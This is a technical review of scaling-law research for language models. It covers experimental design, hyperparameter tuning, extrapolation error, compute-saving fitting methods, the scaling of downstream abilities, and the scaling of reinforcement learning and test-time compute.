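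Suppose both exponents are 0.3, and one law has A = 400 and B = 400 while another has A = 200 and B = 891. At 20 tokens per parameter, the two laws predict the same loss for a model of any size, so no number of runs at that ratio would reveal which law is right. At 200 tokens per parameter, the first law predicts that a billion-parameter model's loss will be 0.96 above the floor, and the second predicts 0.76.

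Kricheli and colleagues proved that the problem arises in four common types of scaling law and gets worse as the two exponents approach each other. They also compared two designs on models of 5 to 77 million parameters. One used 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter, while the other combined ten model sizes with 12 amounts of data, which gave a much wider range of ratios. The narrow design fitted its own data better, but the wide one predicted held-out models better in 97.3 percent of 1,500 comparisons. The wide design's average error on held-out models was about a third lower.

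The choice of design also changed the advice on how large a model to train. On Wikipedia text, the narrow design implied that the best model size grows with compute as C^0.36, and the wide one implied C^0.68. Neither figure is very reliable. The fit behind the 0.68 put the loss floor E at zero, the lowest value the team allowed, which is implausible for natural language.

The 1,500 comparisons are also not fully independent, since those on the same dataset reuse the same training runs with different fitting seeds and laws. In public data from other groups, including models above a billion parameters, wider coverage did better in only about half of the matched comparisons. The mathematical argument against using a single ratio is strong, but the benefit of widening the range in a design that already has several ratios is less certain at larger sizes.

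As an example of a sound design, Kricheli and colleagues suggest splitting 20 runs evenly between 20 and 400 tokens per parameter. This needs more compute, because a run at 400 takes 20 times as much as a run at 20 for the same model. An IsoFLOP sweep already varies the tokens-per-parameter ratio within each budget. Hoffmann and colleagues' runs ranged from about 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter and pass the test easily. Of the 24 published designs that Kricheli and colleagues could check, 13 failed.

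### Small models need the most tuning

Lourie and colleagues, at New York University and Meta, argue that poor tuning is the main reason small experiments fail to show a law. They trained models at seven sizes from 4 to 268 million parameters. At each size they drew random values for seven settings, including the learning rate, batch size and warm-up length. They tried more than 800 combinations at each of the four smallest sizes and 64 at the largest. They saved eight checkpoints from each run and finished training each separately with a falling learning rate, so one run gave results for eight amounts of data.

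They fitted the law to the best results at 4 to 34 million parameters, used the 67- and 134-million models to choose between methods, and kept the 268-million models for the final test. At equal tokens per parameter, that is an extrapolation factor of 64. The outcome depended on how many combinations they used at each size:

| Combinations per size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible law |
| 16 | Too much noise for a reliable estimate |
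| 64 | A visible law that extrapolates poorly |
| 256 | An accurate law |

With the full search, the law's typical error on the test models was about 0.0045 bits per character, a measure of loss that does not depend on how a model splits text into tokens.

Small models need this much searching because few combinations work well for them. Only 7.9 percent of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. Someone who tries four random combinations therefore has a 28 percent chance of finding at least one in that range at the smaller size and a 73 percent chance at the larger. Light tuning makes the smallest models look worse than they are, by an amount that varies from one size to the next, and affects larger ones less.

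Lourie and colleagues also estimate the effective number of settings, meaning the number of independent directions in which a change noticeably raises the loss. It drops to one as models grow. By their formula, the accuracy that takes 100 random trials with two effective settings takes about 14 trials with one and about 860 with three. These figures come from one family of models and one dataset. Lourie and colleagues note that the pattern might differ under μP, which is designed to keep good settings stable as a network gets wider.

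The way parameters were counted mattered less in Lourie and colleagues' experiments. They tried six counts, with and without the embeddings, and every one gave a reasonable law. This need not conflict with Pearce and Song's results, because Lourie and colleagues measured how well the law predicts loss, while Pearce and Song examined the recommended split between parameters and data. Laws fitted with different counts can all predict loss well and still recommend different splits. A similar distinction applies to learning-rate decay, which barely changed the split in Porian and colleagues' work but cut Lourie and colleagues' squared prediction error by 98 percent.

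Heavy tuning is affordable at these sizes. Testing 256 combinations at each of the four smallest sizes takes roughly 1.5e20 FLOP by the 6ND rule, including the extra training from checkpoints. Even at 10 percent utilisation, this would cost about $1,000 on rented H100s, a tiny fraction of what the same search would cost across the whole six-budget sweep.

### Dividing a budget across sizes

A group with a fixed budget still has to decide how many combinations to try at each size. Lourie and colleagues derive a rule for choosing this number in three steps.

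1. They treat the law as a straight line on logarithmic axes. The forecast is then a weighted sum of the measured losses. With four evenly spaced sizes and a target one step beyond them, the weights from smallest to largest are −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. An error at the largest size passes into the forecast in full, while an error at the second-smallest has no effect.
2. After M random trials, the expected gap between the best result and the true optimum shrinks as M^(−2/g), where g is the effective number of settings. With g = 2, doubling the trials halves the gap. With g = 1, it cuts the gap to a quarter.
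3. The best plan is the one in which an extra unit of compute would reduce the forecast's error equally at every size. If w is the absolute weight of a size and c is the cost of one run there, this gives M = (w/(λgc))^(g/(g+2)). The constant λ is the same for all sizes and makes the total match the budget.

Suppose each model size uses four times as much compute per run as the one below it, and g is 1 for the two largest. The largest size gets about 0.8 times as many runs as the next-largest, but about 3.2 times as much compute. The second-smallest size has a weight of zero, so it needs only one run. In general, under this rule, small models get many trials, while most of the compute goes to a few runs of the largest.

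The authors have not yet tried the rule in an experiment. It also leaves out two important sources of error. A real fit has to estimate the floor E, which makes the curve less like a straight line, and no division of the budget helps if the trend changes beyond the largest run. The rule is a reasonable starting point for planning, but it doesn't show how far to trust the forecast.

### How errors grow with extrapolation

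A small error in a scaling law's exponent becomes a large error when the law is extrapolated far. If a law gives the right model size at the largest fitted run but its exponent is too high by d, the model size it gives at an extrapolation factor of F is too large by a factor of F^d.

| Extrapolation factor | Exponent too high by 0.02 | Too high by 0.05 | Too high by 0.23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 times too large | 1.12 | 1.7 |
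| 100 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.15 | 1.41 | 4.9 |
| 33,000 | 1.23 | 1.68 | 11 |

The last column is the gap between 0.73 and 0.50. The 0.02 column is close to the remaining uncertainty in Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent, since an interval 0.045 wide allows an error of about 0.02 in either direction.

The smaller of these errors do little harm when researchers decide how to split compute, because a model up to 2.2 times the best size wastes little of it. If the exponent is wrong by 0.05, the predicted size stays within that limit even when extrapolated to 33,000 times the compute, provided the power law still holds. If the exponent is wrong by 0.23, the predicted size exceeds the limit at about 31 times the compute.

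Forecasts of the loss itself depend more on the floor, E. Suppose the largest fitted run has a loss 1.0 above E, and the fit gives an exponent of −0.17 when the true value is −0.15. The forecast is then too low by 0.044 at 100 times the compute, and by 0.042 at 10,000 times, where little of the excess is left. An error in E does not shrink with scale. The original and refitted Chinchilla values of E differ by 0.12, which is about half the excess of 0.25 that remains at 10,000 times the compute.

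Measurement noise also distorts the forecast more as the target gets further from the measured runs. In the straight-line example with four sizes, the largest model's loss has a weight of 1 in the forecast when the target is one step beyond the largest size. If each step multiplies compute by four, the weight rises to 2.5 for a target with 4,096 times the compute of the largest run. A 1 percent error in that model's loss then becomes a 2.5 percent error in the forecast, which is larger than many of the improvements researchers hope to detect.

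Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range. Pre-norm puts the layers before each block of computation, and post-norm puts them after. The field once took nearly three years to settle the choice. The team fitted scaling laws at 4 and 34 million parameters and checked them at 134 million. They favour pre-norm, which matches current practice, because it was easier to tune and did better within the range of sizes they trained. Far beyond that range, the answer depended on an assumption. If each design had its own minimum loss, post-norm eventually appeared to win, but if both shared the same minimum, pre-norm stayed ahead. The team therefore advises against choosing a design by its extrapolated loss alone. The result is encouraging, but they already knew the accepted answer, so a test on an open question would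 be stronger evidence for the method.

Lourie and colleagues limit their method to changes in the model and its training, with the data held fixed. When the data changes, a lower loss no longer means a more capable model. Testing abilities directly is difficult because, as Porian and colleagues point out, most abilities that large models show without task-specific training do not appear in models this small.

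## Ways to fit a scaling law with less compute

Careful tuning and a wide range of runs make a scaling law more reliable but take more compute. Researchers can reduce the compute they need by doing only the runs that improve the fit most, taking several data points from one run, fitting laws to models that other people have trained, or reusing sets of models released for scaling research.

### Choosing runs one at a time

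In a conventional sweep, researchers fix the whole grid of runs in advance, and many of those runs add little to the fit. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called SL², which chooses each run based on the results so far. The researcher supplies a scaling-law formula, a list of possible runs with their costs, and a target region, meaning the larger models whose loss the law should predict.

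1. Train the cheapest runs on the list, about 2.5 for each constant in the formula. For the five constants of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, that is about a dozen runs.
2. Fit the formula from 64 different starting points. With so few results, quite different sets of constants may fit about equally well. Keep these rival fits, and give each one a weight and a margin of error.
3. For every run not yet trained, estimate how much its result would reduce the uncertainty in the target region. A result can narrow the margin of error around one fit, or it can help rule out a rival.
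4. Divide that expected benefit by the run's cost raised to the power 0.4. A run that costs 100 times as much as another must therefore promise about 6.3 times the benefit to get the same score.
5. Train the affordable run with the highest score, add its result and return to step 2. Stop when the budget runs out.

The team tested SL² on eight collections of finished experiments, with 65 scaling-law problems in all. They hid the results and revealed each one only when the method picked that run. The table averages the scores over the eight collections. A score of 1 means perfect prediction of the target region, 0 means no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score means worse than that. The three budgets were 1, 5 and 10 percent of the full training cost for six collections, and 20, 35 and 50 percent for the other two.

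| How the runs were chosen | Smallest budget | Middle budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.46 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Cheapest first | −0.51 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| V-optimal design | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| SL² | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

V-optimal design, an older statistical method, also picks runs to reduce prediction error in the target region, but it relies on a single best fit. It does almost as well as SL², so most of the gain comes from choosing runs by their effect on the forecast, and keeping multiple candidate fits adds little on average.

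Fitting the formula to every available run gives an average of 0.71, less than SL² achieves at its largest budget. The formula is an approximation, so fitting it to many small runs can produce a trend that does not hold for large ones.

The smallest budget is risky. In the paper's main example, SL² used 1 percent of the compute in Step Law's runs to find a near-optimal learning rate and batch size for a billion-parameter model. But across the ten formulas the team tried on those runs, the average score was −0.66 at that budget and only 0.22 at 10 percent. *Spend Less, Fit Better* also warns that the method may fail if the trend changes abruptly beyond the small runs and the formula does not allow for it. Choosing runs one at a time is also slow for a group that could train many models in parallel.

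### Searching over training settings

Much of the compute in a well-tuned sweep goes to runs that never enter the fit, because the law uses only the best result at each compute level. In *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs*, Jha, Onuţu and colleagues (2026) try to avoid those runs with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model, called a surrogate, to the results so far and uses its predictions to pick the next run. Their surrogate predicts loss from model size, data and training settings.

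The team made two changes to the standard technique. The search starts with runs that need little compute and moves up one level at a time, so it can't use much compute before it has results from small models. The team then fits the law using the surrogate's predictions for the runs it didn't train.

Their main test replays 909 runs from OpenEuroLLM, a European language-model project, with models of 48 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The full grid of runs took 1.45e23 FLOP, which would cost about $255,000 at $2.50 per GPU-hour and 40 percent utilisation. With 1 percent of that compute, the predicted loss for a run at 1e25 FLOP differed from the full grid's prediction by 1.1 percent on average. With 10 percent of the compute, the difference was 0.04 percent.

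Jha and colleagues report using 10 to 100 times less compute than the full grid. These figures support that claim for this one dataset, although the paper's results section gets the same range by comparing versions of the search with each other. The errors measure agreement with another fitted law, since nobody in the study trained a model at 1e25 FLOP. The largest real run in the test used only about twice the compute of the largest run available for fitting.

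The method did poorly on Step Law's runs, missing most of the best results until it had used nearly the whole grid. The team suspects that the many bad training settings in that dataset misled the surrogate. If so, the method works worst on experiments that involve the most tuning, where saving compute would help most.

### Stopping unpromising runs early

In *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning*, Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2026) start training every model but finish only some of them. They use successive halving, a technique from hyperparameter tuning. With 16 models, for example, the budget can be split into four equal rounds. All 16 models share the first quarter, the eight with the lowest loss share the second, the best four share the third, and the best two share the fourth. Each of the last two models uses 23 percent of the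 total compute, while each model dropped after the first round uses less than 2 percent. They then fit the scaling law to all the training curves, including those of the dropped models.

The team tried this on 90 training curves from models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. The method used 76 to 98.7 percent less compute than training every selected model in full, and the fitted laws stayed fairly close to those from the complete curves. In the case with the largest saving, 20 models used a total of 1e19 FLOP instead of 7.7e20, which would cost roughly $18 instead of $1,360 on rented H100s.

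That comparison overstates the method's savings, because a well-planned sweep would not train every small model to the end either. At the largest saving, the best loss among the pruned runs was about 0.6 to 0.7 higher than full training would have reached. The team compared laws over the range from 1e18 to 1e20 FLOP, but the pruned runs did not cover the upper part of that range.

Successive halving also favours small models, which reach a low loss with little compute and then level off. To correct for this, Schram and colleagues added a surrogate that predicts how each curve will continue. The surrogate helped them find models with a lower final loss, but did not consistently improve the scaling law. Compared with the law fitted to the same models trained in full, the fit was slightly worse at the smaller of two budgets and slightly better at the larger.

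### Several data points from one run

Most large language models have trained with a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate smoothly until training ends. Halfway through, the learning rate is still high, so the model's loss is worse than that of a model whose schedule was set to end at that point. A researcher who wants to measure the loss at four amounts of data therefore has to train the same model four times from the start.

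Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024) avoid most of this repetition in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*. They train each model once at a constant learning rate and save checkpoints. From each checkpoint they want to measure, they run a short cooldown, in which the learning rate falls to zero. The loss at the end of each cooldown is one data point.

Suppose the sweep needs results at 10, 15, 20 and 25 tokens per parameter. Four separate runs take 70 tokens per parameter in total. If the cooldown makes up the last tenth of each length, the main run has to reach 22.5 and the four branches add 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, for a total of 29.5, or 42 percent of what the separate runs take. With these lengths and the model sizes from the Chinchilla paper, Hägele and colleagues estimate that the sweep would have needed 2.36e23 FLOP instead of 5.59e23. At the prices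 used above, that is about $415,000 instead of $980,000.

The two schedules gave nearly identical losses for models of 33 to 360 million parameters. A one-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens also had almost the same average benchmark score with either schedule. There is little evidence at larger sizes, since the one test with 8 billion parameters covered only 12 billion tokens. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) partly explains why the cooldown matters. In a theoretical bound on the loss, a constant learning rate leaves a logarithmic term that the cooldown removes.

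The saving applies only to varying the amount of data. Each new model size, learning rate or batch size still needs its own main run. Step Law's formula also implies that the best learning rate changes with the length of training, so one constant rate can't be ideal for every branch. Between 10 and 25 tokens per parameter, however, the best rate differs by only about 30 percent. The branches also share a starting point and most of their training data, so an unlucky run shifts all its data points together. A fit that treats those points as independent will look more certain than it is.

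Even so, this is probably the safest way for a group that trains its own models to save compute, because it doesn't require guessing which runs will be informative. Lourie and colleagues similarly took eight data points from each of their runs.

### Fitting laws to other people's models

Developers have released hundreds of models, and testing a finished model takes far less compute than training one. But developers use different data and methods, so two models with equal training compute can differ widely in ability. A single curve of ability against compute therefore fits these models badly.

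Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, get around this by using benchmark scores in place of compute. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. Three combined scores captured about 97 percent of the variation. Within a family, each combined score S rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

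S ≈ θ log C + ν

The constants θ and ν differ between families because some developers get more ability from the same compute. The team then fitted a single S-shaped curve for all families that predicts performance on a harder task from the three combined scores.

They fitted the curves on 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (about 8.4e22 FLOP) and tested them on 30 models trained with more. The combined scores predicted the results of those 30 models much better than training compute did. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. This is stronger evidence than most tests of scaling laws provide, because nobody could adjust the published formulas to fit the new results.

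But the test used the new models' own scores on the standard benchmarks. It shows that performance on one task can be predicted from performance on others, which is useful for anyone designing a benchmark or a prompting technique. To forecast a model's performance before it is trained, a researcher also needs θ and ν for its family, which come from smaller models trained in the same way. Ruan and colleagues accept that their method can't replace training runs for choosing pre-training settings.

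Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, keep compute as the yardstick but change what they predict. Instead of the average score, they estimate the score that only the top 2 percent of models exceed at a given level of compute, after whatever further training developers have given them. They call this the capability boundary:

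boundary = y₀ + H × σ(a + b log C)

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, y₀ is the lowest score and H is the height of the rise. The data cover about 5,000 models with existing scores and more than 2,000 that the team tested. At 1e24 FLOP, the boundary is 83 percent on an instruction-following test and 54 percent on a set of hard mathematics problems.

To test whether the boundary lasts, the team fitted it to one period's models and counted how many of the next period's models exceeded it. On four of six benchmarks, the share was within two percentage points of the intended 2 percent. This test is fairly easy to pass, because a flat line that ignores compute missed the target by only 3.6 points on average across all six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the fitted curve. The mathematics boundary kept rising, and in a separate fit based on model size, the attainable score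 for a 13-billion-parameter model went from 3 percent at the start of the data to 94 percent at the end.

The mathematics result shows the main weakness of the approach. A boundary describes what developers have managed so far, and a better training method can raise it without extra compute. Zhang and colleagues also restricted their tests over time to compute levels that both periods covered, so their results give some evidence about whether a law holds over time but none about whether it extrapolates to larger models.

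### Reusing released testbeds

Models from different developers vary in too many ways for researchers to isolate the effect of any one choice. A team can avoid this problem by training a set of models with a consistent method and releasing them as a testbed.

In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three datasets. They used 5 to 640 tokens per parameter, so the set suits questions about small models trained for a long time. From five small runs totalling 2.4e19 FLOP, they predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens to within 0.7 percent, at an extrapolation factor of about 370.

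Those five runs would cost about $40 on rented H100s, but the method's full cost includes the 435 models the team first trained to find good settings. The team then kept four configurations that followed the overall trend. It had already seen on another dataset that these predicted its larger models well, so the forecast was less of a blind test than it appears. Predicting abilities took more compute and worked only for an average over 17 tasks. On single tasks, the error was sometimes above 80 percent.

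*Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) released 255 models from IsoFLOP sweeps between 1e18 and 1e20 FLOP, with 85 models trained on each of three datasets. Repeating the work would cost at most about $45,000, assuming every run used the largest budget. That is a small expense for a company but a large one for many university groups.

Anyone with a new test set can run it on these models and see how the results change over a hundredfold range of compute, without training anything. Held and colleagues did this for regional varieties of English. Loss fell for all of them as compute increased, but the gap with American English widened for Nigerian English and narrowed for Canadian English, which a test at a single model size would not have shown.

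The Gemstones testbed includes models of up to 2 billion parameters with many combinations of width and depth, so researchers can check whether a scaling law depends on the shape of the network. DataDecide trains models of up to a billion parameters on 25 collections of text to test whether small models can be used to identify the best training data for larger ones.

Finished grids also reduced the compute needed to test SL² and Bayesian optimisation, since both teams replayed existing runs instead of training new models. The grids' designers had already found sensible ranges for model size, data and settings. A group working with an unfamiliar architecture has to find those ranges first, and the tests don't measure how much compute that takes.

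### What still has to be trained

Cheaper fitting lowers the total cost only slightly when the run that checks the forecast costs much more than the sweep. The six-budget sweep described earlier costs about $5,500, and a validation run at an extrapolation factor of 100 costs about $53,000. Cutting the sweep's compute by 90 percent saves about $5,000, or 8 percent of the total. The saving is larger when the sweep includes tuning. With 16 combinations of settings at every point, the sweep costs $88,000, and the same cut lowers the total from $141,000 to about $62,000.

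None of these methods reduces the compute needed for the validation run. Skipping that run is riskier after a fit that used less compute, because there are fewer results that could reveal a mistake. Small runs, however well chosen, can't show whether the trend holds at larger scales. Released models can replace a validation run only if they include a large model trained with the same method and data.

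New architectures and datasets also need new runs, because researchers can't learn how an untried design scales by analyzing existing models. A group could still use a testbed's released models as the baseline and train only its new design, with the same data and compute budgets. It would have to tune that design separately.

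## Testing whether abilities, and not only loss, improve with scale

Researchers can measure loss at any model size, so even a run costing a few dollars adds a point to a loss curve. Test scores are less informative for small models, which stay close to chance on anything hard. Guessing gets about 25 percent on a multiple-choice test with four options and zero on a test that requires working code. With 1,000 four-option questions, guessing usually scores between 22 and 28 percent, so a model that scores 26 percent may be no better than guessing.

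*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) therefore fits its laws only to runs that score at least five percentage points above chance. This rule excludes the cheapest runs in a sweep. Suppose models start to beat chance on some test at 1e20 FLOP. Only the top two of the six budgets in the $5,500 sweep described earlier would then provide information about the ability. To get six informative budgets, a group would have to extend the sweep to 3e22 FLOP, which would cost about $547,000, a hundred times as much.

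Sometimes extra compute doesn't improve a model's abilities at all. Krajewski and colleagues at Apple trained models on C4, a collection of ordinary web text, and the models stayed at chance on code and mathematics up to 6e21 FLOP.

### From the probability of the right answer to accuracy

A model that picks the wrong option still gives the right one some probability, which usually rises long before accuracy does. Researchers call measures like this probability soft metrics. To forecast accuracy, they usually use a scaling law to predict the model's loss on the right answer alone, then an S-shaped curve to convert that loss into accuracy. Meta used a version of this method for its Llama 3 models.

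The table shows how this works on an imaginary four-option test. The loss on the right answer, L, is 0.3 + 1.1 × (C/1e19)^(−0.1), where C is training compute. Curve 1 converts L into accuracy with the formula 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + e^(10(L − 0.85))), so accuracy rises from chance toward a perfect score as L falls. Curve 2 has the same shape but levels off at 70 percent.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of one run | Loss on right answer | Accuracy, curve 1 | Accuracy, curve 2 |
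|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e19 | $18 | 1.40 | 25% | 25% |
| 1e20 | $176 | 1.17 | 28% | 28% |
| 1e21 | $1,760 | 0.99 | 39% | 39% |
| 1e22 | $17,600 | 0.85 | 62% | 56% |
| 1e23 | $176,000 | 0.74 | 82% | 65% |

The loss falls steadily from the first row, so the first stage can use every run. The second stage needs larger runs, because both curves fit the three smallest runs equally well but differ by 17 points at 1e23 FLOP. Choosing between the curves takes at least one run at 1e22 FLOP or more, and possibly several, because a gap of six points is not much larger than the noise in many tests. Soft metrics make the early part of the trend visible, but testing the second stage still requires paying for models that are good at the task.

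The method also requires a right answer whose probability can be measured. It works for multiple-choice tests but poorly for programming, because many different programs can solve the same problem.

### Predicting accuracy directly from compute

Krajewski and colleagues skip the intermediate step. They first rescale accuracy so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, and call the result Q. Their law is:

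−log Q = A/C^α

A and α are constants fitted separately for each test. If Q is 0.5 at some budget and α is 0.2, a hundred times the compute raises Q to about 0.76. On a four-option test, accuracy rises from 62.5 to 82 percent.

The study included 130 experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens. A run at both maximums would cost about $63,000 on rented H100s. In the main test, every run used 20 tokens per parameter. The law was fitted to runs between 3e18 and 6e21 FLOP, then used to predict the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. Errors on individual benchmarks ranged from 0.5 points on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

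In a separate comparison, the direct law was off by 1.5 points on average and the two-stage forecasts by 4.4 to 4.7. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to errors in the first stage growing in the second. That is plausible, because the accuracy curve is so steep in the middle that a small error in loss changes the score a lot. However, an extrapolation factor of 6.7 is much smaller than the 190 in the Chinchilla test. Krajewski and colleagues also found that the fits become reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs from test to test, and a group can't know that threshold for a new ability until it has trained models beyond it.

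### The finding that 39 percent of tasks scaled reliably

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) is much less encouraging. It re-examined 46 tasks from the testbed that Gadre and colleagues released, plotting scores on each task against the models' loss on held-out text. On 18 tasks, or 39 percent, performance improved smoothly enough to fit a simple formula. The other 28 included tasks on which larger models did worse, tasks on which scores rose and then fell, and tasks with no trend, a very noisy trend or a sudden jump in scores.

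They also found that a choice as small as which text to measure loss on can reverse a conclusion. When they measured loss on C4 text, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama, another web collection, appeared to follow the same law on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. When they measured it on computer code instead, C4 looked clearly better. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the same change reversed which dataset looked better.

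This result and Apple's seem to conflict partly because the two studies define success differently. Lourie, Hu and Cho treat a sudden jump as irregular because nobody could have predicted it from the smaller models. The Apple formula allows an S-shaped curve, and Krajewski and colleagues leave out the runs before the jump when they fit it. The studies also use different tests. The 46 tasks include many from BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of the kind that Krajewski and colleagues warn may improve in steps. They chose twelve popular benchmarks instead and trained every model with one recipe.

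Some of the irregularity comes from the experiment rather than the ability being tested. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one group's models because the models' losses covered too narrow a range. They did show a trend in another group's models, whose losses covered a wider range. CommonsenseQA scores went up and down in one set-up but followed a clean scaling law in another that offered more answer choices. The 39 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many abilities scale predictably in general. It is better evidence that researchers need to check whether scores on a given test do.

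### Tests where the model writes its own answer

None of those 46 tasks asked the model to produce an answer freely, as users do. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied two that do, GSM8K and a harder set of competition problems called MATH. They used Pythia, a public family of models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters with many saved checkpoints. Their measure was the pass rate, the share of problems a model solves in a given number of attempts. They fitted:

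−log(pass rate) = E₀ + C₀/C^α

E₀ is a floor, as in the loss formula. The team then held out the largest model, trained with 2.16e22 FLOP, and tried to predict its pass rate on GSM8K from models trained with less compute. With either one attempt or a hundred per problem, the forecast became reliable only when the fit included a checkpoint within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. Its error then settled at around 10 percent of the logarithm of the pass rate, so for a true pass rate of 5 percent, the forecast could be anywhere from 3.7 to 6.7 percent.

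If the same limit held for much larger models, forecasting a run at 1e26 FLOP would require one at 1e24, which costs about $1.8 million. The limit comes from a single old model family, so this is only a rough guide. OpenAI extrapolated further, forecasting GPT-4's pass rate on some coding problems from models trained with about a thousandth of its compute.

Two other laws, one based on parameters and tokens and one on the probability of a model solution, predicted the largest model's performance about equally well. On GSM8K, the model-solution law's constants settled much earlier, using checkpoints with 100,000 times less compute than the target. On MATH, its exponent didn't settle until checkpoints had about 100 times less compute than the target, whereas the compute law's exponent settled at about 1,000 times less. The early stability on GSM8K didn't make the forecasts more accurate.

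Schaeffer and colleagues estimate the floor E₀ at about 2 for a single attempt at GSM8K, which means that no amount of compute would lift the pass rate above 14 percent. This conflicts with the Apple study, in which Krajewski and colleagues use no floor. Their published errors imply that their larger models scored around 58 percent on the same test. Those models trained on a mixture that was one tenth mathematical reasoning, while Pythia's training text was more general. The floor therefore looks like a property of Pythia and its data rather than of the test, and a law fitted to one model family can be quite wrong about how another improves with scale.

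### Models with equal loss

If abilities depended only on loss, researchers could run cheap experiments on loss and leave abilities alone. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, give the best evidence for a version of this idea. They took over 6,000 checkpoints and compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on test questions. The two followed a shifted power law:

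test loss = K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses the model could reach on each kind of text, and K and κ are fitted constants. The team then changed one part of the setup at a time. Model size, context length and optimiser settings made little or no difference to the curve. Even replacing the transformer, the standard design for language models, with Mamba, a quite different design, barely changed it. Changing the training data changed the curve a lot, and even removing duplicates from a dataset shifted it slightly.

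Lourie and colleagues rely on this finding in their 2026 work on small experiments, but they interpret it as a claim about capabilities. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss on the correct answers, not the share of questions that models answered correctly. On one set of hard science questions, Mamba never beat chance, even though its test loss followed the law. Other studies have found that models with the same loss tend to get similar scores, so Lourie and colleagues' interpretation may often be right.

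This finding is compatible with the 39 percent result, because two models with equal loss can have equal scores on a task even if scores rise and fall as loss decreases.

### Scaling reinforcement learning

All of this concerns pre-training, after which developers train models further with reinforcement learning. In this stage, a model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The compute used for this stage has risen quickly. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used 100,000 H800 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, about 3.75 percent of that model's pre-training compute, and OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between two generations of its reasoning models.

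*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) was the first large public study of how this stage scales. The team, most of whom did the work at Meta, used over 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200s. That comes to about $1 million at the $2.50 per hour used for H100s, or $3.8 million at the $9.52 quoted earlier for a B200, which is closer to a GB200.

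They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems and kept 1,000 back. In the standard set-up, each training step used 48 problems with 16 attempts at each. Every 100 steps they measured R, the share of attempts at the held-back problems that succeeded, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. With B = 2, a run that uses three times C_mid has made 90 percent of its total gain.

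The team tested individual design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL, and then removed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Finally, they used ScaleRL to train a model for 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first 50,000 closely matched the rest. A larger model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, also followed the curve fitted to its first 16,000 GPU-hours when training continued to 45,000.

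Recipes differed in their ceilings as well as their speed. Computing the last layer in a more precise number format raised the starting recipe's estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, well outside the 0.02 margin the team found between repeated runs. In the finished recipe, the same change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. Larger batches and longer answers performed worse early on but ended higher, so a group that compared recipes only on short runs would have chosen worse ones. The larger model overtook the smaller one's final result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

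The forecasts are good, but they are easier than those in pre-training because they extrapolate by a factor of only two or three. The team also predicted the second half of a run from its first half, with the model and data unchanged. The method doesn't show how the ceiling depends on model size or pre-training, which Khatri and colleagues leave to later work. It also works only for stable recipes, and some of the alternatives broke down after a few thousand hours.

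Here too, a convenient measure did not always track real ability. In runs with small batches, success on the held-back problems kept rising while scores on other tests stopped improving. For the main recipe, though, scores on a mathematics competition rose along with the curve.

### Compute spent on answering

A trained model can also do better by using more compute on each question, either by reasoning longer or by trying several times. If each attempt at a problem has an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63 percent. A test score therefore depends on how much compute the tester allows as well as on the model's training.

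The number of attempts allowed changes the fitted scaling law. In Schaeffer and colleagues' fits for GSM8K, the floor E₀ fell from about 2 with one attempt to almost zero with 100. The exponent α rose from 0.12 with one attempt to 0.38 with 10,000, so ten times the training compute removes about 24 percent of the reducible part of −log(pass rate) with one attempt and 58 percent with 10,000. Krajewski and colleagues found a similar interaction on coding problems, where extra attempts helped more when the model was trained with more compute.

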